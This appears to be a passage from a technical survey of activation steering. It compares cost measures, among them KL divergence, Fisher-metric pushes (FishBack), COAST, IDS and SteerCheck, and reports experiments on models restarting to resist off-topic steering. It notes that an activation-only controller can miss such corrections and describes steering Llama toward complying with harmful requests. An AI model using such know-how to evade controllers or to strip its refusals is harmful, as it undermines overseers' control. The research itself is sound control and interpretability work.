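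These figures count only recoveries with an explicit restart, so the smaller models may recover more often than the figures show. The researchers also chose the steering layer for Llama-3.3-70B partly because it produced clearer examples of the behaviour. The difference between models may come from size, architecture or training, and five models aren't enough to separate these causes.

To find the components responsible for these corrections, McKenzie and colleagues looked for features whose activity differed between answers matched to their questions and answers paired with the wrong questions. Switching off the 26 features they found reduced successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, within the margin of error of 3.8%. The 26 features therefore contribute to the behaviour, but most of it remains without them. About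 half of them were no more active, or were less active, when the answer didn't match the question, so they aren't simply detectors of off-topic text.

Much of the correction seems to be a response to the text itself. The researchers gave the model the off-topic beginnings of steered answers as the start of its own answer and let it continue without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts succeeded. With steering on throughout, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of answers to the same questions, and about half of the restarts succeeded. The lower restart rate is partly a selection effect, because the researchers had left out questions on which the model corrected itself early. Still, off-topic text is evidently enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes the restart less likely to succeed.

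McKenzie and colleagues argue that something beyond the text also helps the model stay on topic after a restart. In 447 episodes, the text after the correction scored 54.5 on average. When they gave the steered model an equally long on-topic passage to continue, the continuation averaged 30.4, compared with 8.7 without the passage. But the 447 episodes include only corrections that improved the answer, while the continuations include failures. This selection could explain much of the 24-point gap, so the result is weak evidence for an internal mechanism that resists steering.

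A model can learn to report steering without becoming more resistant to it. In tests by Fonseca Rivera and Africa, all five models trained to detect steering became easier to steer towards wrong answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because the original models often produced gibberish under strong steering, while the trained ones wrote fluent wrong answers.

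Steering at more layers can renew a push that fades with depth, but it may not stop the model from correcting itself in the text. In the experiments of McKenzie and colleagues, the push was present at every generated token, and the model still sometimes restarted. Steering more layers would leave the off-topic words in the text, where later tokens could still attend to them. It might suppress the restarts by making the steering stronger, or cause more of them by making the text more obviously wrong. McKenzie and colleagues steered only one layer, so their results don't show which would happen.

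Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. A controller that measures only activations could miss such a correction, because the added vector can keep the reading at the steered layer near its setpoint while the text returns to the original question. To respond to the correction, the controller would also have to measure the text and adjust its steering from token to token.

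## Measuring what an intervention costs

Steering at more layers can renew an effect that fades, but whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of the extra interventions. Researchers measure cost by the squared size of what they add to the activation, its size relative to the activation, the number of layers steered, the computing time, the change in the model's predictions, or the loss of fluency and ability. These measures can rank two interventions differently, as squared and absolute sizes did in the four-layer example.

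### Size relative to the activation

*Angular Steering* (2025) reports that activations grow exponentially longer with depth in every model it covers, at different rates even within one model family. If a layer adds an update f to a state x, the new squared length is

‖x + f‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x · f + ‖f‖²

so the vector gets longer unless f points strongly enough against x. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) gives the same explanation.

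*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore defines steering strength as a fraction of the current activation's length, because a fixed coefficient could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. The following invented example shows how much the choice of unit matters:

| Cost | One push of 4 at layer 24, where activations have length 200 | Pushes of 2 at layers 6 and 7, where activations have length 20 |
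| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervention energy | 16 | 8 |
| Size relative to the activation | 2% | 10% at each layer |
| Layers steered | 1 | 2 |

The two early pushes use half the energy, but each changes its activation five times as much in relative terms.

Measuring pushes by relative size also changes which schedule minimizes the total. If Nₖ is the activation's length at layer k, the optimal push at each layer is proportional to gₖNₖ² instead of gₖ. In the four-layer example, with gains of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, suppose the activation doubles in length at each layer. The best single layer is now layer 4 instead of layer 3, and steering it alone gives a total 1.42 times the minimum. The corresponding ratio under ordinary energy was 1.93, so spreading the push across layers reduces the total by less here.

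Late layers can seem harder to steer simply because their activations have larger norms. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 46% of the sparse autoencoder features tested at layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model failed to reach the steering threshold at any strength tried, but larger coefficients might have worked.

### The cheapest direction for the model's predictions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much steering changes the model's predictions, so unlike either kind of size, it accounts for how later layers affect the push. If p is a token's probability before steering and p′ its probability afterwards, the divergence is the sum of p · ln(p/p′) over all tokens. If two tokens start at 50% each, shifting them to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.020. Shifting them to 70% and 30% doubles the shift but gives 0.087, about four times as much.

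Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, look for the push that changes a concept by a set amount while moving the predictions as little as possible. For a small change Δλ in the final state,

KL ≈ ½ ΔλᵀHΔλ

The matrix H is the Fisher information of the output, which is the covariance of the vectors that turn the final state into token scores, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The penalty under H is zero for a change that raises the scores of all likely tokens equally, and large for one that favours some likely tokens over others.

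A push δh at an earlier layer reaches the final state as Jδh, where J is the product of the later layers' Jacobians. Substituting this gives the cost at the steered layer:

KL ≈ ½ δhᵀGδh, with G = JᵀHJ

This is what it means to pull the Fisher metric back to a layer. Now let β be the concept's direction in the final state and q = Jᵀβ the direction in which the concept score rises fastest at the steered layer. The task is to minimise the cost subject to qᵀδh = ρ, where ρ is the desired change in the score. At the minimum, the gradient of the cost must be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, so Gδh = νq for some number ν. Solving for δh and choosing ν to meet the constraint gives

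δh = ρG†q / (qᵀG†q)

G† is the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when G has one.

Let G be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. Then G†q = (0.25, 1) and qᵀG†q = 1.25, so the push with the lowest cost is (0.2, 0.8). Its cost is ½(4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.4. The plain push along q, (0.5, 0.5), changes the concept score by the same amount but has a cost of 0.625. If energy is used as the cost instead, the plain push has the lower cost, at 0.5 compared with 0.68.

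How much the cost can be reduced depends on how much G's eigenvalues differ. If they lie between a and b, the cost of the plain push is at most (a + b)²/(4ab) times the minimum. In this example that limit is 1.5625, and the plain push reaches it, since 0.625/0.4 = 1.5625. If q were (1, 0), the two pushes would be identical.

Wang and colleagues steer one layer at a time, and their formula gives a minimum cost of ρ²/(2qᵀG†q). If J and H are invertible, qᵀG†q equals βᵀH⁻¹β, which does not depend on the layer. For small pushes and one next token, the minimum cost of a freely chosen vector is therefore the same at every layer, and dividing the vector among several layers does not reduce it.

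With a fixed vector at each layer, spreading the intervention across layers can lower its cost if the side effects cancel. Suppose one layer's vector moves the output by (1, 0.5) and another's by (1, −0.5), where the first number is the change in the concept and the second is an unwanted change. If H is the identity, either vector alone has a cost of 0.625, while applying half of each moves the output by (1, 0) at a cost of 0.5. Identical side effects don't cancel, and neighbouring layers often have similar steering vectors, so much of their side effects probably overlaps.

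### FishBack in practice

The experiments used three changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". The researchers steered until the target form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the two forms' combined probability. To exclude this intended change, they measured the off-target KL, which compares the predictions for all other tokens with and without steering, after rescaling each set of probabilities to add up to 1.

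The table shows the median ratio of each alternative's off-target KL to FishBack's. For the two larger models, it covers only early and middle layers.

| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Activation Addition | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| FishBack's procedure without the metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

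The third row isolates the metric's contribution, because the rest of the procedure stays the same. The ratios include only cases where both methods reached the target. On Qwen, FishBack reached 68% to 75% of targets, depending on the layer, and Contrastive Activation Addition reached 52% to 55%.

FishBack's advantage almost disappeared about three quarters of the way through the larger models. Only one of 18 comparisons was significant at layer 24 of Llama, and two of 18 at layer 27 of Qwen. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to G being less uneven there. That can't explain the Llama result, because the ratio of G's largest to smallest measured eigenvalue was nearly the same at layer 16, where FishBack still had an advantage, as at layer 24 (about 4,000 and 3,900). Their other explanation, that the saving depends on how the concept's direction lies relative to G, fits better. At the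 deepest layers, a measure of this alignment had a rank correlation with the saving of 0.50 on Llama and 0.62 on Qwen.

FishBack also doesn't push exactly along the formula's direction, because that direction can make very slow progress towards the target. It fixes the cosine between the push and q at 0.5 on the larger models, which takes about four times the energy of a push along q for the same small change in the concept. On GPT-2 Small, the cosine is 0.3 and the push takes about eleven times the energy. One intervention can therefore change the predictions much less than another while using much more energy.

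A further theorem links the formula to off-target KL, but the link is weaker than the paper suggests. It relies on the verb forms having a small share of the probability, but the rule for selecting test contexts required the three most likely tokens to be verb forms with a combined probability of at least 70%. The measured reductions are real, but they concern the less likely tokens.

Computing time is a serious obstacle. On the larger models, steering a single next token starts with 140 multiplications by G, each of which takes two partial forward passes and one backward pass. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost that is faster to compute, δhᵀΣδh, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over ordinary activations x. It needs no Jacobians, and the paper's method, COAST, adds only 0.9% to 4% to running time. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the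 cost had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on six benchmarks, so it tracked lost ability well on that model.

### Effect and damage as strength increases

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies how the effects of steering change as the coefficient α grows. In its simplified setting, each concept is a set of tokens and the trained model reproduces its training data perfectly. Steering then multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) and rescales the results to add up to 1. M is the token's average log-probability after prompts with the concept, minus its average after prompts without it.

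Suppose "walked" has M = 0, "happy" has M = 1 and "ecstatic" has M = 2:

| Strength α | "walked" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 1.58 |
| 6 | 0.05% | 2% | 98% | 6.76 |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of "happy" first rises and then falls as "ecstatic", which has a higher M, replaces it. A proof shows that nearly every token's probability rises and falls this way, while the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. By the time the concept is almost certain, the model may be repeating the same word.

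They measure damage by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. In their model, when the steering strength α is small, cross-entropy rises in proportion to α², so doubling α quadruples the damage but only about doubles the gain in concept probability. They conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance, but this assumes perfect training. In an imperfectly trained model, weak steering could happen to reduce cross-entropy.

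The researchers tested these predictions by steering single layers in eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters. Results differed by depth:

| Depth | Likeliest tokens at high strength | Concept probability | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | Often unrelated to the concept | More erratic | U-shaped near zero, then level |
| Middle | Related to the concept | Mostly S-shaped | U-shaped near zero, then level |
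| Late | Mostly related to the concept | Mostly S-shaped | U-shaped near zero, then level |

Early steering can therefore do the same kind of damage with less of the intended effect. For the concept "evil", stronger steering also lowered scores on the MMLU exam.

The concept curves don't measure text quality, because the judge, another language model, counted a text as a success if it contained any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. With Gemma 3 1B, the judge initially counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced a false early peak. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of that peak.

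### Why very large pushes saturate

The simplified model has no limit on damage, but in real transformers cross-entropy levels off because of normalisation. After a push αv, the final state is

x + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything the later layers add, which stays bounded because each layer works on a normalised input. Eventually αv dwarfs the other two terms. The final normalisation then removes its length and leaves only its direction, and the prediction no longer depends on the prompt.

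For example, suppose the state is (0, 10) and we push it along (1, 0). A push of 10 turns the state by 45 degrees, a push of 100 by 84 degrees, and a push of 1,000 by 89 degrees. The push of 1,000 uses a hundred times the energy of the push of 100, but the normalised state is almost the same after either. Once the push is this strong, steering more layers in the same direction also adds energy with little further effect. Energy therefore exaggerates the difference between two very strong interventions that have both already ruined the text.

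Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the steering strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a chosen limit.

### Keeping activations in their usual range

*In-Distribution Steering* (IDS; Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate limit on steering strength for each activation. The method collects activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour and projects them onto the principal components that explain 40% of the variance. It then uses the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each deviation by the usual variation in that direction, to measure how far a steered activation lies from this set. IDS adds the largest multiple of the steering vector that keeps this distance within the 95th percentile of the set's own distances.

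Suppose the desired activations are one-dimensional and follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so about 95% of them lie between 6.1 and 13.9. Unlike LiSeCo, which makes the smallest permitted correction, IDS makes the largest. It moves an activation of 4 up by 9.9 and one of 12 up by 1.9, so both end at 13.9. It therefore acts like a setpoint controller whose setpoint is the far edge of the usual range.

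The Mahalanobis distance used in IDS and COAST's cost can rank the same two pushes in opposite orders. If activations average zero and have a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along another, a push of 1 along the first direction has a COAST cost of 4 but a squared Mahalanobis distance of only 0.25. A push of 1 along the second direction has a value of 1 on both measures. COAST penalizes changes more along directions that the model uses heavily, while IDS penalizes changes less when they resemble ordinary variation.

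IDS steers every layer whose steering vector separates the two sets of prompts well enough, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) above 0.7. The researchers compared it with Contrastive Activation Addition and MERA on open-ended questions, using six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A positive behaviour score is the share of undesired answers that steering corrects, and a negative one is the share of desired answers that it spoils. These are averages over the six models:

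| Method | Behaviour score | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IDS | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, coefficient 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, coefficient 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

IDS changed behaviour most, but its perplexity was slightly higher than that of Contrastive Activation Addition. MERA sometimes collapsed. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests, MERA's perplexity reached 27.5, against 5.4 for IDS. But they had calibrated MERA's threshold on a text-message spam task, so better calibration might have prevented the collapse.

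The average steering coefficient over layers and tokens also differed on Gemma-2-2B. It was 0.08 for Contrastive Activation Addition and between 0.12 and 0.33 for IDS. The coefficients were closest on harmful requests, where the two methods did about equally well (0.93 and 0.92) and IDS had higher perplexity. Part of IDS's advantage elsewhere may come from stronger steering.

Still, the average coefficient alone doesn't explain MERA's collapse. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.28 for both harmful requests and questions about short-term rewards, but perplexity was 18.1 on the harmful requests and 3.9 on the reward questions. The steering vectors may differ in length between tasks, but the result fits the idea that where steering moves the activation matters more than the size of the coefficient.

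Capping each layer's activation makes it safer to steer several layers, because a layer adds little if earlier steering has already brought the activation to the limit. A cap can also make it necessary to steer several layers, since no single layer may push the activation past its limit. IDS became less effective when the required F1 score rose above about 0.8, which left fewer layers to steer. However, the cap ignores the 60% of the variance outside the chosen components, and a steered state within the usual range may still be one that no prompt could produce.

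### Which cost to charge for reliable behaviour

For reliable behaviour, unwanted changes and failed prompts are the costs that matter, while energy and the number of layers steered matter only as far as they predict these. A good first measure is how much steering changes predictions on prompts it should not affect. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) adjust each steering vector's coefficient until the KL divergence on neutral prompts, measured over 16 tokens, lies between 0.09 and 0.11. They point out that vectors of equal length can differ in how strongly they affect the model.

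This budget works for any number of layers because it measures their combined effect at the output. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) describes a similar limit for three adjacent layers steered together, but measures the KL divergence on the text being generated. Measuring over several tokens also matters because later tokens can attend to the states that steering changed at earlier layers.

A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee success. In a small test in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), all seven successful interventions had a divergence below 12, but so did twelve failed ones. Steering within a fixed budget can also backfire on some prompts. When Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy within their budget, the average score rose by 4.2, but the score fell by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 questions.

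Failures on individual prompts therefore need to be measured separately, as does lost ability, such as the drop in MMLU scores under Activation-LQR. A fair comparison would tune one-layer and many-layer steering to the same KL divergence on neutral prompts, then count the prompts on which each fails or makes a good answer worse. Extra layers would be justified only if they reduced failures. Nelwan and Wicaksono's fixed sets of three layers would probably do poorly on this test, because they spoiled far more correct answers than single layers did. Steering that adds only the correction the current activation still requires at each layer has a better chance.
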